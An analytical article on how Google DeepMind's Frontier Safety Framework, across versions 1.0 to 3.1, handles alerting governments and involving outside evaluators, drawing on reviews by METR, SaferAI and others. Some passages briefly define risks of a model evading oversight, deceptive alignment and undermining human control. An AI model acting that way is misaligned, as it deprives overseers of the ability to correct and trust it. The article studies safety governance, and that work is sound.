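# Google DeepMind's 2024 statement on involving outside experts and governments in AI safety decisions

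## What did Google DeepMind say in May 2024 about involving outsiders?

Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory that builds Google's Gemini models, published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. The framework is a policy for detecting and reducing severe risks from the company's most capable models, such as a model helping someone carry out a biological attack. DeepMind's rivals Anthropic and OpenAI already had similar policies, called the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework respectively. The companies wrote these policies for themselves, so it matters a lot whether outsiders see the test results or check the decisions.

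Version 1.0 has two sentences about involving outsiders, near the end, in a list of future work. Google DeepMind wrote that it was exploring when to alert outside bodies and would explore how to involve independent third parties. It did not promise governments and experts a part in safety decisions, though people commonly retell it that way.

### How version 1.0 worked

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* starts from the Critical Capability Level (CCL), a level of ability at which a model could pose heightened risk of severe harm if nobody acted to reduce it. The company's researchers identified CCLs by tracing the main ways a model could cause harm in a given field, then working out the minimum abilities it would need to do so. They listed seven CCLs in four fields: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. One cybersecurity CCL is the ability to fully automate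 opportunistic attacks on organisations with weak defences.

The company planned "early warning evaluations", tests that a model should pass some time before it reaches a CCL. It aimed to run them each time a model's effective compute (a measure combining model size, data and algorithmic progress) grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after its main training run. The tests had to give at least one full testing interval's warning, so that in principle no model could cross a CCL unnoticed between rounds.

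A model that passed a set of these tests had met an "evaluation threshold". The company would then plan a response using two kinds of mitigations. Security measures, in five levels, protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Deployment measures, in four levels, limit misuse by users. If the right mitigations were not ready, the company would pause development or deployment, or add further protocols such as more precise tests. Google had not yet decided which mitigations went with which CCL.

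Google DeepMind itself picks the CCLs, designs and runs the tests, writes the plan and judges whether the mitigations suffice. At one of the higher deployment levels, a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weak points, must validate the safeguards before release, but the text does not require that team to come from outside the company. METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did help with the thinking behind the policy, and the company thanks it in the acknowledgements for its expertise.

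### The two sentences

Google's introduction to the framework lists outside involvement as the last of four core components of "Responsible Capability Scaling", the general approach behind policies of this kind. The first three are to identify dangerous levels of capability, to detect when models attain them and to plan mitigations in advance. The fourth is, "where appropriate", to "involve external parties in the process to help inform and guide our approach". Each of the first three has a numbered step in the framework, but outside involvement has only the final item under "Future work", headed "Involving external authorities and experts".

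In that item, the company wrote that it was "exploring" internal rules for telling "relevant stakeholder bodies" about a model, for instance once the model has met an evaluation threshold. The sentence is loosely worded, but the company would presumably also share, "in some cases", its "mitigation plans as well as post-mitigation outcomes". It also said it would "explore how to appropriately involve independent third parties" in its risk assessment and mitigation processes.

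This wording is loose, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve developers' policies, found that vague commitments make it hard to predict a company's decisions or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. Outsiders can check a promise to involve them if it has five parts: a binding verb, a named outside party, a trigger, a stated role for that party (or stated content for the message) and a date.

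| Part of a firm commitment | Alerting outside bodies | Involving third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Binding verb | No: "exploring" | No: "explore how to" |
| Named outside party | No: "relevant stakeholder bodies" | No: "independent third parties" |
| Trigger | In part: evaluation thresholds, as an example | No |
| Role or content | In part: news of the threshold; plans and outcomes "in some cases" | In part: two areas of work, no task |
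| Date | No | No |

Both sentences are weak mainly because of their verbs. In the first, the company was only exploring internal policies, not committing to alert anyone, and it could adopt or drop those policies without telling anyone. The second sounds firmer because it begins "We will", but a single meeting would satisfy it. It is hard to think of evidence that could show the company had broken either one. The rest of the framework is worded similarly. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critic's post from the days after the launch, noted that the company used "aim" a lot and never used "commit".

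The trigger is the most promising part of the item. Evaluation thresholds are designed to be met before a model reaches a CCL, so an alert then would reach a government or a safety institute while the company was still deciding what to do. The disclosure clause that Google DeepMind (2025) announced with version 2.0 applies later, once a model has reached a CCL and poses an unmitigated risk. But in version 1.0 the early trigger is only an example of what a policy might contain.

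Google aimed to have "this initial framework implemented by early 2025", but that target probably didn't cover the item on outsiders, which was on a list of issues the company aimed to address "in future versions of the Framework". Google could therefore have implemented version 1.0 in full and on time without any procedure for alerting anyone.

### Governments and thresholds

The item does not use the word "government". The closest term is "authorities", in the heading, and the "stakeholder bodies" in the sentence below it could be regulators, safety institutes, industry associations or something else. Third parties might help to assess or reduce a model's risks, but Google kept the decision on where to set the thresholds, or CCLs, for itself.

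The looser version may come partly from the launch publicity. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's announcement, looked forward to working with industry, academia and government "to develop and refine the Framework". Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, reported for the news site Semafor that the company would work with other companies, academia and lawmakers to improve it. Such work could in principle extend to the CCLs, which are part of the framework, though neither text states this. Helping to improve a policy also differs from having a say when a particular model nears a dangerous level.

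Google DeepMind had been more forthcoming about seven months earlier, when it answered questions from the UK government before the first AI Safety Summit. It called the choice of what test performance counts as safe enough "a normative decision that needs to be taken in a legitimate way" (Google DeepMind, 2023), which is an argument for involving people other than the developer in that decision. It also said it was already working with evaluators and red-teamers outside Google "to ensure independent evaluation", and it named "disclosures to appropriate stakeholders" as a measure it might recommend for riskier models. The 2024 plan to explore how to involve third parties seems like a step back from this, although the comparison isn't quite exact, because the 2023 statement covered testing in general and the 2024 one covered severe risks.

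Google also had a firmer model available in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a menu of good practices for leading developers that version 1.0 cites in its first footnote. It advises developers to inform the relevant authorities when a model meets a risk threshold, along with the proposed mitigations, and to inform them again before deployment, once the developer has applied the mitigations and assessed the remaining risk. Google's sentence follows the same sequence of threshold, mitigation plan and outcome after mitigation. It looks like the UK recommendation with the instruction removed, although Google does not describe it that way. The guidance also suggests that developers consult outside stakeholders, including governments, when setting thresholds, and version 1.0 has no equivalent. The guidance was not binding, and the UK government wrote that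 it was not mandating any particular combination of policies.

### The Seoul commitments

Four days after the launch, sixteen companies including Google agreed to voluntary promises at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out these promises and deals with outsiders in several places.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments call for outside input on risk thresholds, which version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework did not. Companies are to set out the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and these thresholds "should be defined with input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States. Companies' risk assessments should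 consider internal and external evaluations, again "as appropriate", with external ones including, for example, those by independent third-party evaluators and home governments. Companies should also share with trusted actors, including home governments, the more detailed information that they cannot make public.

A further paragraph requires each company to explain "how, if at all," external actors take part in assessing the risks of its models, judging whether its safety framework is adequate, and checking whether it follows that framework. The words "if at all" allow a company to answer that nobody does, but it still has to answer. Google's own item had no date, but the signatories in Seoul undertook to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025, which gave the company a deadline of sorts for its explanation.

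Measured by the same five parts, the Seoul text is better than version 1.0 but still not good. It identifies home governments as a party, gives them a role, and sets a date for the published framework. However, it has no trigger for telling a government about a particular model, and "as appropriate" qualifies most of the passages about outside involvement. The plainest promise is in the preamble, where the companies affirm, without a qualifier, their commitment to current best practices, including "internal and external red-teaming" for severe and novel threats. Within a week, Google had said it would explore how to involve third parties in its risk assessment and had also signed up to outside red-teaming, which is one way of doing so. In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Google DeepMind's general counsel,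 Tom Lue, welcomed the agreement and said it would help establish important best practices.

### The case for tentative wording

Google had reasons for its wording. It called this first version of the framework exploratory and based on preliminary research, and Dragan and colleagues described the risks as "beyond the reach of present-day models". Three members of the safety staff, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), later responded to the criticism in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. They agreed that the framework contained no commitments and explained that the science was at an early stage and best practices would need to evolve. They added that the policy had to cover many different deployments across Google, whereas a smaller developer might have one chatbot and one API, and that this affected how the company dealt with stakeholders. It was also unclear whom a developer should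 tell, since the UK government had conceded in 2023 that the relevant authorities "may still be under development".

These are fair points, but they justify caution about some parts of the framework more than others. If nobody knows how to measure a model's ability to help with a biological attack, a company is right to hedge about where the CCL lies and which mitigations will be enough. Telling an outside body that a model has passed a test takes much less science. The company needs only a test, which it had undertaken to design, and a body to tell. At least one candidate existed, since by October 2023 Google DeepMind was already collaborating with the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce on access to models for selected researchers. The immaturity of the science is also a reason to want someone else to check the results.

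Google's policy was a first version, but that only partly explains its noncommittal wording about outsiders. OpenAI's policy was also an early one, yet it said that the company's evaluations and mitigations "will be audited by qualified, independent third-parties". Google's statement used no such binding verb and gave outsiders no specific task. Anthropic had written that external audits should support the verification of its measures at a future, more dangerous level of capability. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named an auditor or a date, and OpenAI left the frequency of audits to an internal group and its own leadership and board. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), METR's comparison of the three policies then in existence, summarizes all three companies' passages on accountability as "exploratory intentions".

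Shah and colleagues also replied that what matters is "whether the work is actually done", and they pointed to the dangerous-capability tests the company had run and reported for its Gemini 1.5 model. Those tests are evidence of diligence, but they don't bear on outside involvement because the company ran them itself.

The defence's weakness is that it has no end date. One reader, commenting on *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* on the LessWrong forum, asked what would have to happen before it became reasonable to expect commitments, and compared the company's position to a request for "a blank check". However, the part of the defence that relies on risks being distant will stop applying as models improve. Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that things had changed a lot since their August 2024 update and that "we are now fully in the midgame".

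## Did later versions make the language firmer?

Later versions made the language somewhat firmer. Google has revised the framework three times since May 2024. From version 2.0 on, the framework names governments as the bodies Google would tell about a dangerous model and lists what it might tell them. But the event that would prompt Google to tell them comes later and is rarer than the example in version 1.0, and Google has never bound itself to tell or involve anyone.

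The revisions are version 2.0 (4 February 2025), version 3.0 (22 September 2025) and version 3.1 (17 April 2026). Version 3.1 seems to be current. It is the last entry on Google DeepMind's own list of versions, and Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026), published on the trade site PPC Land, reported that it was still current in late September. In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still used a type of threshold that the company had introduced in version 3.1.

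### What the company aims to tell governments

Version 2.0 still lists future work, but Google removed the item on outside authorities and experts. It also removed an item on matching mitigations to CCLs because it had done much of that work. Version 2.0 recommends a security level for every CCL that concerns misuse. Google probably removed the item on outsiders for a similar reason, since the main text now has passages on both authorities and experts.

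One of these is the disclosure clause. It applies when Google judges that a model is at a CCL and creates an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". In that case the company aims to share information with "appropriate government authorities" where this will help the development of safe AI. The information may include:

- the characteristics of the model that bear on the risk
- evaluation results, such as how the company designed the tests and what they found
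- mitigation plans, and how the company expects them to reduce the risk.

All of this is subject to confidentiality, security and the protection of proprietary information. The company wrote only that it "may also consider disclosing" information to organisations other than governments.

The clause has hardly changed since. In version 3.0, Google changed "information" to "relevant information" and gave the purpose as the safety of frontier AI. In version 3.1, it changed one spelling. The table applies the five-part test from the previous section to each version.

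| Telling governments | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding verb | No: "exploring" | No: "aim to share" | No: as 2.0 | No: as 2.0 |
| Named outside party | No: "relevant stakeholder bodies" | In part: "appropriate government authorities" | In part: as 2.0 | In part: as 2.0 |
| Trigger | In part: evaluation thresholds, as an example | Yes, but narrow: a CCL reached, with an unmitigated and material public risk | Yes, but narrow: as 2.0 | Yes, but narrow: as 2.0 |
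| Content | In part: news of the threshold; plans and outcomes "in some cases" | In part: three kinds of information that "may" be included | In part: as 2.0 | In part: as 2.0 |
| Date | No | No | No | No |

The clause improves most on version 1.0 in its content. A government official can tell roughly what a notification would contain. However, Google mentioned "post-mitigation outcomes" in version 1.0, and the later list has no equivalent, so a government might learn what the company planned to do about a risk without learning whether it worked.

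The trigger is now definite but hard to meet. The model must have reached a CCL, not just approached one. The risk must be unmitigated, material and a matter of overall public safety, and sharing the information must be useful. Google itself judges whether all these conditions are met. The glossary in version 3.1 defines alert thresholds and safety cases but not "unmitigated", so it is unclear whether the clause covers a risk that the company has reduced by half.

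The rest of the policy makes the clause even less likely to apply. Under version 2.0, a model that has reached a CCL goes on general release only after a corporate governance body approves its safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced the severe risks to an appropriate level. If the company follows its own rules, a model with an unmitigated risk should not be on general release. The clause would therefore mostly apply to a model the company was holding back, or to one whose safeguards had failed after release. A government would want to hear about either, so the clause is worth having. But it provides for an emergency notice, whereas the alert the company was exploring in 2024 would have been closer to a routine one.

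### One model under two versions

Suppose Google tests whether a new model can help with biological attacks. The model crosses the alert threshold, called the evaluation threshold in version 1.0. Google's staff study the model and conclude that it has reached the CCL. They build safeguards and write a safety case, the governance body finds the case adequate, and the company releases the model.

Version 1.0 gave passing the threshold as an example of when the company might alert outside bodies. If the company had adopted such a policy, a safety institute might have heard about the model at that point, and in some cases seen the mitigation plan and later the outcome. The clause in force since version 2.0 doesn't call for a message at any stage, because the company has judged the risk to be mitigated even though the model has reached a CCL. The clause also wouldn't have applied if the staff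 had decided that the model was still short of the CCL.

If the staff are wrong and the safeguards are weak, an early alert could let an outside expert read the plan and object before release. Under the clause, the company's mistake prevents that alert, because the trigger depends on the same mistaken judgement. The clause therefore seems to systematically exclude the cases in which a second opinion would help most.

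Two points support the clause. First, Google never promised the early alert, so the comparison is between a published aim and a policy that may never have existed. Second, alert thresholds are meant to trigger early, so some alerts will concern models that turn out to be harmless, and a full report on each could spread sensitive details about dangerous capabilities for little benefit. However, Google has not given this second point as its reason, and a short first notice without the technical details would avoid most of the problem. The later versions do not prevent Google from telling a government early.

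Version 3.1 adds that the company's response plan may include "updating the alert threshold" if a model passes the threshold but the company finds that the risks are acceptable and the CCL is still distant. This is reasonable when a test has turned out to be too easy, but an outsider might want to review the decision, and the disclosure clause does not cover it.

### A smaller set of dangers

The clause also came to cover less in version 3.1, though its wording didn't change. This version added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which sit below CCLs and mark abilities that could lead to "significant but not severe" harm. One of the two TCLs concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The other concerns stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to work out and use details of the setting it runs in. Google assesses models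 against TCLs and applies proportionate mitigations, but its aim to inform governments still applies only to CCLs.

This doesn't weaken the language on the first TCL, because earlier versions had no such lower level. But the second TCL marks the point at which, without further mitigations, Google cannot rule out that a model would significantly undermine human control. Version 2.0 defined a CCL, Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, in almost the same way, so a model that reached it and posed an unmitigated risk to the public could have triggered the disclosure clause. In version 3.1 the same ability is only a TCL, and the clause no longer covers it.

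The practical loss may be small, because the company had already described its approach to this risk as exploratory in version 2.0 and called the CCLs for it "illustrative" in version 3.0. One benefit is that a model that reaches this TCL now gets periodic risk assessments, including of risky uses inside the company. But only the company sees those assessments unless it chooses to share them.

### Outside testers and experts

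Version 2.0 replaced the 2024 statement's second sentence, on involving independent third parties, with two passages. Google wrote that it "may use additional external evaluators" if it needed their expertise to provide further evidence of how close a model was to a CCL. It also wrote that when a model reached an alert threshold, it would analyse the risk, "involving internal and external experts as needed".

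These passages are more concrete than anything in version 1.0. The evaluators would test a model for particular abilities, and there is a specified point at which the experts might be consulted. But the company decides whether it needs either. The phrase "as needed" also covers internal and external experts together, so the company could consult only its own staff and still follow the policy.

In version 3.0, Google replaced the sentence on external evaluators with a looser one, writing that it conducts further analysis, including a review of "external evaluations" and other information, "as appropriate". The verb is stronger, since "conduct" has replaced "may use", but Google no longer mentions getting outsiders to test a model. It could review external evaluations by reading results that somebody else had published. Google kept the passage on experts and extended it to TCLs in version 3.1.

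Version 3.0 added a reference to governments. Google wrote that, "where appropriate", it "may engage relevant and appropriate external actors, including governments" to inform how it develops and deploys models. This is the closest any version comes to the popular retelling of the 2024 statement, in which governments help to make safety decisions. But the sentence has so many qualifiers that it commits the company to very little, and it describes general practices without mentioning decisions about particular models. In version 3.1, the company removed one of the two uses of "appropriate".

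The introduction also changed slightly. The company first promised to involve external parties "where appropriate", but since version 3.0 it has promised to do so "where required or appropriate". The new wording allows for outside obligations, such as laws, although the company does not say in the framework what those obligations might be.

| Involving third parties | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
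| Binding verb | No: "explore how to" | No: "may use"; "as needed" | No: "may engage"; "as needed" | No: as 3.0 |
| Named outside party | No: "independent third parties" | No: external evaluators and experts | In part: adds "governments" | In part: as 3.0 |
| Trigger | No | In part: an alert threshold, for experts; need for another signal, for evaluators | In part: an alert threshold, for experts | In part: as 3.0, plus assessment against a TCL |
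| Role | In part: two areas of work, no task | In part: test abilities; help analyse risk | In part: help analyse risk; inform practices | In part: as 3.0 |
| Date | No | No | No | No |

The wording on testing was most specific in version 2.0 and became vaguer after that. All three later versions also omit two other things from 2024. The company had written of "independent" third parties but now writes of "external" ones, a weaker term because a tester can work outside Google and still depend on it for money or access. It had also planned to explore a role for third parties in its mitigation processes. In the later versions, an internal governance body reviews the safety case, with no stated role for outsiders.

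A member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, reached a similar view of the latest text in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026). The paper welcomed the TCLs and the tighter security but noted that the framework leaves open when the company would involve outside experts, what role they would have and what information they would receive.

### The councils disappear

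Outsiders can also hold a company to account by knowing who inside it makes the decisions. Version 2.0 was fairly good on this. It named three internal councils as examples of bodies that would review and approve the response plan when a model reached an alert threshold: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was implementing the framework.

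In version 3.0, the company no longer names the councils, referring instead to "the appropriate governance function" or "appropriate corporate governance bodies". It also dropped the statement that such bodies would approve every response plan, though they still review safety cases before release. The councils were internal and may well still exist, but a journalist or official who wants to ask who approved a model can no longer find a named body in the text.

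In version 3.0, the company did add a check on itself by committing to update the framework at least once a year, after assessing whether the policy was still suitable and whether the company had followed it. It gave this review to its own governance bodies, though an external audit would have been a natural fit. In version 3.1 it changed "updated" to "reviewed", so a year can now pass without a new version.

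Version 3.1 also has a new one-paragraph section headed "Governance and Accountability", in which Google describes "a well-established and comprehensive internal governance structure" with legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating concerns. Google doesn't mention any outside body there. As the post from the Centre for the Governance of AI pointed out, Google also doesn't say who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

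### How the company explained the changes

Google DeepMind has said little about why it reworded these passages. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), its announcement of version 2.0, presents three key updates: security levels, the procedure for deployment mitigations, and deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. The disclosure clause is not among them. It appears near the end as an example of working with "partners across society", and the announcement does not explain why the company would wait until a model had reached a CCL.

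In the same announcement, the company went further and wrote that questions such as the right capability thresholds and mitigations "will require the input of broader society, including governments". That goes well beyond the policy it published that day, which has no procedure for collecting such input and bases its CCLs on the company's own analysis. In the policy's acknowledgements, Google does thank the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, and six other organisations for their input, whereas in version 1.0 it thanked only METR. Google does not say what the seven organisations advised or whether it took the advice, and versions 3.0 and 3.1 have no acknowledgements.

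Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, announced version 3.0 and said it built on collaboration with experts in industry, academia and government. They explained a new CCL for harmful manipulation and a fuller account of risk assessment, but not why the sentence on external evaluators had been removed. For version 3.1, the company added a short note to the same post, describing TCLs as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. None of the six changes in the 3.1 change log concerns outside parties.

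The company made its language firmer on other subjects over the same period. In version 2.0 it wrote that it "intend[ed]" to evaluate its most powerful models regularly, and that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In version 3.0 it wrote that "we conduct a risk assessment" before a new frontier model's first external deployment, and it dropped the remark about other developers. By September 2025 the company was confident enough to state plainly what its own staff do, but it had not stated plainly what it would tell a government. This weakens the defence Shah and colleagues offered in 2024, that the science was too young for commitments.

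## How did outside reviewers judge the language?

Most reviewers found the passages on involving outsiders vague, though few examined them closely. Google got very low marks for outside checks on its work and better marks for the disclosure clause, because it at least lists what Google might tell a government. The reviewers judged different versions by very different methods, so their verdicts aren't directly comparable.

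### First reactions to version 1.0

Zach Stein-Perlman, who pointed out in May 2024 that Google never used the word "commit", compared version 1.0 with Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. Stein-Perlman found no external evaluations or accountability, only an intention to explore them. Google had also not promised to publish its test results or to announce when a model met a threshold, although Stein-Perlman acknowledged that it had published results for its recent models. Stein-Perlman did not object to companies describing loose plans, but wanted them to make firm commitments as well and to keep the two clearly separate.

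The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was kinder about this part of the framework. In *On DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework*, a long commentary on version 1.0, Mowshowitz wrote only that involving external authorities and experts "seems like a good idea", without saying whether Google had promised to act on it. Mowshowitz agreed with Stein-Perlman that the document as a whole was "weak and unambitious", but thanked Google for publishing it, since outsiders can only criticise plans they can see.

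Mowshowitz also compared how often each company planned to test its models as they grew. Google aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold and OpenAI at every twofold. OpenAI's wording was the strictest, but Mowshowitz doubted that the company would follow it, and wrote that "a safety framework you do not adhere to is worth nothing". Companies may not follow the other policies compared below either.

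Both writers gave their own reading of the language, without a scoring system. Neither asked which "stakeholder bodies" Google had in mind or what those bodies could do with an alert.

### METR describes and SaferAI grades

METR's reports describe safety policies without grading them, although METR is sometimes taken for another critic of the wording. The August 2024 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* described Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as having the same exploratory intentions on accountability. METR has a stake in the subject because it introduced the concept of these policies in 2023 and helped Google with version 1.0.

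In the December 2025 edition, METR sorted twelve companies' policies under nine headings and recorded accountability in all twelve. It defines accountability as "intentions to implement both internal and external oversight mechanisms" that encourage a company to carry out its policy properly. For Google, METR quotes only the disclosure clause under this heading. It lists Google's policy as version 3.0 but quotes the clause from version 2.0, an error that makes no practical difference.

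A policy doesn't need much to count as covering METR's heading. For Cohere, a Canadian AI company, one METR excerpt describes a chief scientist with the final say over releases, and another describes a set of documents for customers and others. Neither passage mentions anyone outside Cohere checking the policy. Every company passes, so readers can't use the heading to tell which has the stronger safeguards.

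SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, published its first ratings in October 2024, when version 1.0 of the framework was in force. Those ratings covered all of a company's public documents, including research papers, so they don't measure the framework's wording alone. SaferAI's later study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), looked only at the frameworks. It scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria, using version 3.0 for Google. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Each criterion gets one of seven scores from 0% to 100%, and "we may consider" earns less than "we will".

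Google scored 20% overall, just above the median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. On risk governance, which covers decision-making, oversight and audits, Google scored 11% in the main results, and only Magic and Cohere scored lower.

METR counts accountability as present in Google's policy, while SaferAI scores parts of it near zero. These findings are compatible because METR checks whether a company has written anything under the heading, while SaferAI rates how far the company has bound itself to each practice. A SaferAI score of 10% means that a company has "barely acknowledged" a practice, which is enough for METR's table. A reader who saw only that table could think that Google and Anthropic had made similar promises.

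### Google scores better on telling than on being checked

Several of SaferAI's criteria deal directly with outsiders. The table gives Google's score on each and the highest score among the twelve companies.

| What SaferAI looked for | Google | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review of the company's analysis of how harm could occur | 0% | 50% |
| Outside vetting of its methods for testing capabilities | 10% | 25% |
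| Outside repetition of those tests | 10% | 50% |
| Outside verification of security measures | 0% | 25% |
| Outside verification of safeguards against misuse | 0% | 25% |
| External audit | 10% | 90% |
| Sharing evaluation results | 50% | 90% |
| Sharing information with industry and governments | 50% | 90% |
| A promise not to interfere with outside findings | 0% | 0% |

Google scored 50% on criteria that involved giving outsiders information, and 10% or 0% on those that involved outsiders checking its work or writing up their findings.

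For external audit, Stelling and colleagues looked for outside reviews of a company's risks, its controls and its adherence to its own framework. They called Google's references to outside expertise "tentative" and noted that the company did not mention independent external review. They gave Google 10% for internal audit because it did not specify who would carry out its yearly self-assessment or how that body would stay independent.

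The reviewers' score for repeating tests may be slightly generous. They justified it with Google's statement that it "may use additional external evaluators", a sentence from version 2.0 that Google removed in version 3.0. They made another mistake in Google's favour by praising its three named safety councils, even though their own list of changes shows that Google had taken the names out.

The information-sharing scores support the earlier finding that the disclosure clause is strongest on content. Google earned its 50% because it lists the kinds of information it would share, and lost marks because "appropriate government authorities" is vague and the verbs are weak. It scored 43% on the broader measure of transparency of evaluation results. That figure is a rounded weighted average of its 50% for sharing results, which counts for 85% of the measure, and its 0% for promising not to interfere,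 which counts for 15%. To earn full marks for sharing, a company would have to commit to publishing its assessments and notifying the authorities whenever a model crosses a risk threshold.

All twelve companies scored zero on non-interference because none had promised in its framework to let outside evaluators write their reports independently. A company that promises outside testing but can edit or suppress the report still controls what everyone else learns from it.

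The study's figures are sometimes inconsistent. A summary table in its appendix gives Google 10% for sharing information with industry and governments, while the main text and the detailed entry both give 50%. The intended score is probably 50%, since the written reasoning supports it. The same appendix puts Google's governance score at 12% instead of 11%.

These discrepancies hardly affect the overall score, because the criteria on outsiders carry little weight in it. External audit makes up half of the audit category, which is a fifth of governance, which is a quarter of the total, so it counts for 2.5% of the overall score. Matching the best audit promise of the twelve would have raised Google's overall score by only two percentage points. The overall 20% is therefore a poor guide to how Google treats outsiders, and the individual scores are much more useful.

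Google got low marks on involving outsiders, but its document was quite precise on some other subjects. The company scored 75% for tying levels of capability to levels of security, and was one of only two to score above zero for stating those security levels in measurable terms.

### What other companies were willing to write

G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, received the highest score for external audit, 90%. It promised annual external audits of its compliance with its framework, and outside expert advice on its assessments of capabilities and safeguards. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write this framework, so the text's fit with SaferAI's criteria is unsurprising. Stelling and colleagues suggested that companies with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

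Anthropic scored 75% for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it wrote that it would commission a third-party review roughly once a year to check whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. The review would cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written a risk report without judging whether the report was right. Though limited, this promise meets four of the five parts of the test used for Google's wording. It has a binding verb and a defined task, and its yearly schedule provides both a trigger and a date, but it doesn't name a reviewer. G42's promise does equally well on the test.

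OpenAI scored 50% in the main text, though the appendix has 75%. It required independent security audits for models above a certain level of capability. It would also work with third parties to test its safeguards, but only if it judged that a release warranted this and good outside testing was available, which is weaker than the audit promise in its first policy. So Google is not the only company to have softened its wording on outside checks. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went further in August 2025. It dropped a commitment to external testing of its safeguards and replaced a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" with "may notify".

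Anthropic's policy also had a firmer rule on telling governments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes Anthropic's commitment to notify a relevant US government entity if a model needed stronger protections than its ASL-2 Standard, its baseline set of safeguards. The rule applied even if the stronger protections were in place and working, a case Google's disclosure clause did not cover. Anthropic's rule also had gaps, since it did not name the entity or set a deadline.

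Anthropic replaced version 2.2 in February 2026, after SaferAI's assessment had closed, so these comparisons don't describe Anthropic's current promises. But they show that in 2025 Anthropic, a direct competitor working with the same immature science, was willing to write "we will" about both audits and governments.

### How much weight the scores can bear

Because SaferAI scored documents and not conduct, Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underrate a company that is careful in private but publishes little, and overrate one that makes detailed promises and breaks them. They cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card (the usual report on a model's testing and limits), despite a commitment to share evaluation results. They argue that outsiders can't tell these cases apart without independent auditing.

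They also measured whether a company had made a commitment, not whether it was a good one. A company could score well on external audit and then hire an auditor with little expertise or independence. The authors also accept that reasonable people might disagree about a passage's score. To allow for this, two further researchers checked all the scores for consistency, and the authors published their reasoning for each one.

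SaferAI's standard is aspirational. Aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop the practices it expects, and a company that copied the best wording from all twelve frameworks would still score only 51%. Google's 20% is therefore less damning than it sounds. On governance, however, copying the best wording would earn 75%, and Google scored 11%. SaferAI suggests that companies could borrow governance practices such as audits and risk committees from other industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. If so, Google's low governance score has little to do with the youth of the science, which its safety staff gave as their reason for avoiding commitments.

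A broader objection to firm wording is that, in a new field, it may tie a company to a rule that turns out to be wrong. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may suit a policy whose main purpose is to help a company learn, but they find it less suitable for one meant to let outsiders hold the company to account. The passages on governments and third parties surely serve the second purpose, so the case for flexibility is weakest for them.

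Rankings also depend on what a reviewer includes. Stein-Perlman, who found Google's 2024 policy weak, still gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% on AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of their wider records. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their own focus on explicit commitments, whereas other assessments also credit things like safety research and model cards. They add that Google relies more than Meta on discretionary language.

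### Verdicts from 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also covers more than documents. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, including Google DeepMind's answers to a survey. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. Version 3.1 came out about seven weeks before the cutoff, but some of the additions the index credits, such as coverage of manipulation, date from version 3.0.

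Google DeepMind received a C overall, third behind Anthropic's C+ and OpenAI's higher-scoring C. It also got a C for its safety framework and a C- for governance and accountability. The index recommends that the company establish an independent audit, appoint an executive risk officer and make clear who has the authority to decide. According to the index, it is unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives.

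These recommendations closely match SaferAI's findings, but the two aren't fully independent. The index grades safety frameworks under the same four headings SaferAI used, from risk identification to risk governance, so it was likely to find similar gaps. The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold, but did not include this among its key recommendations for Google. The panel may have given Google credit for the disclosure clause, but that clause doesn't promise such a notice either.

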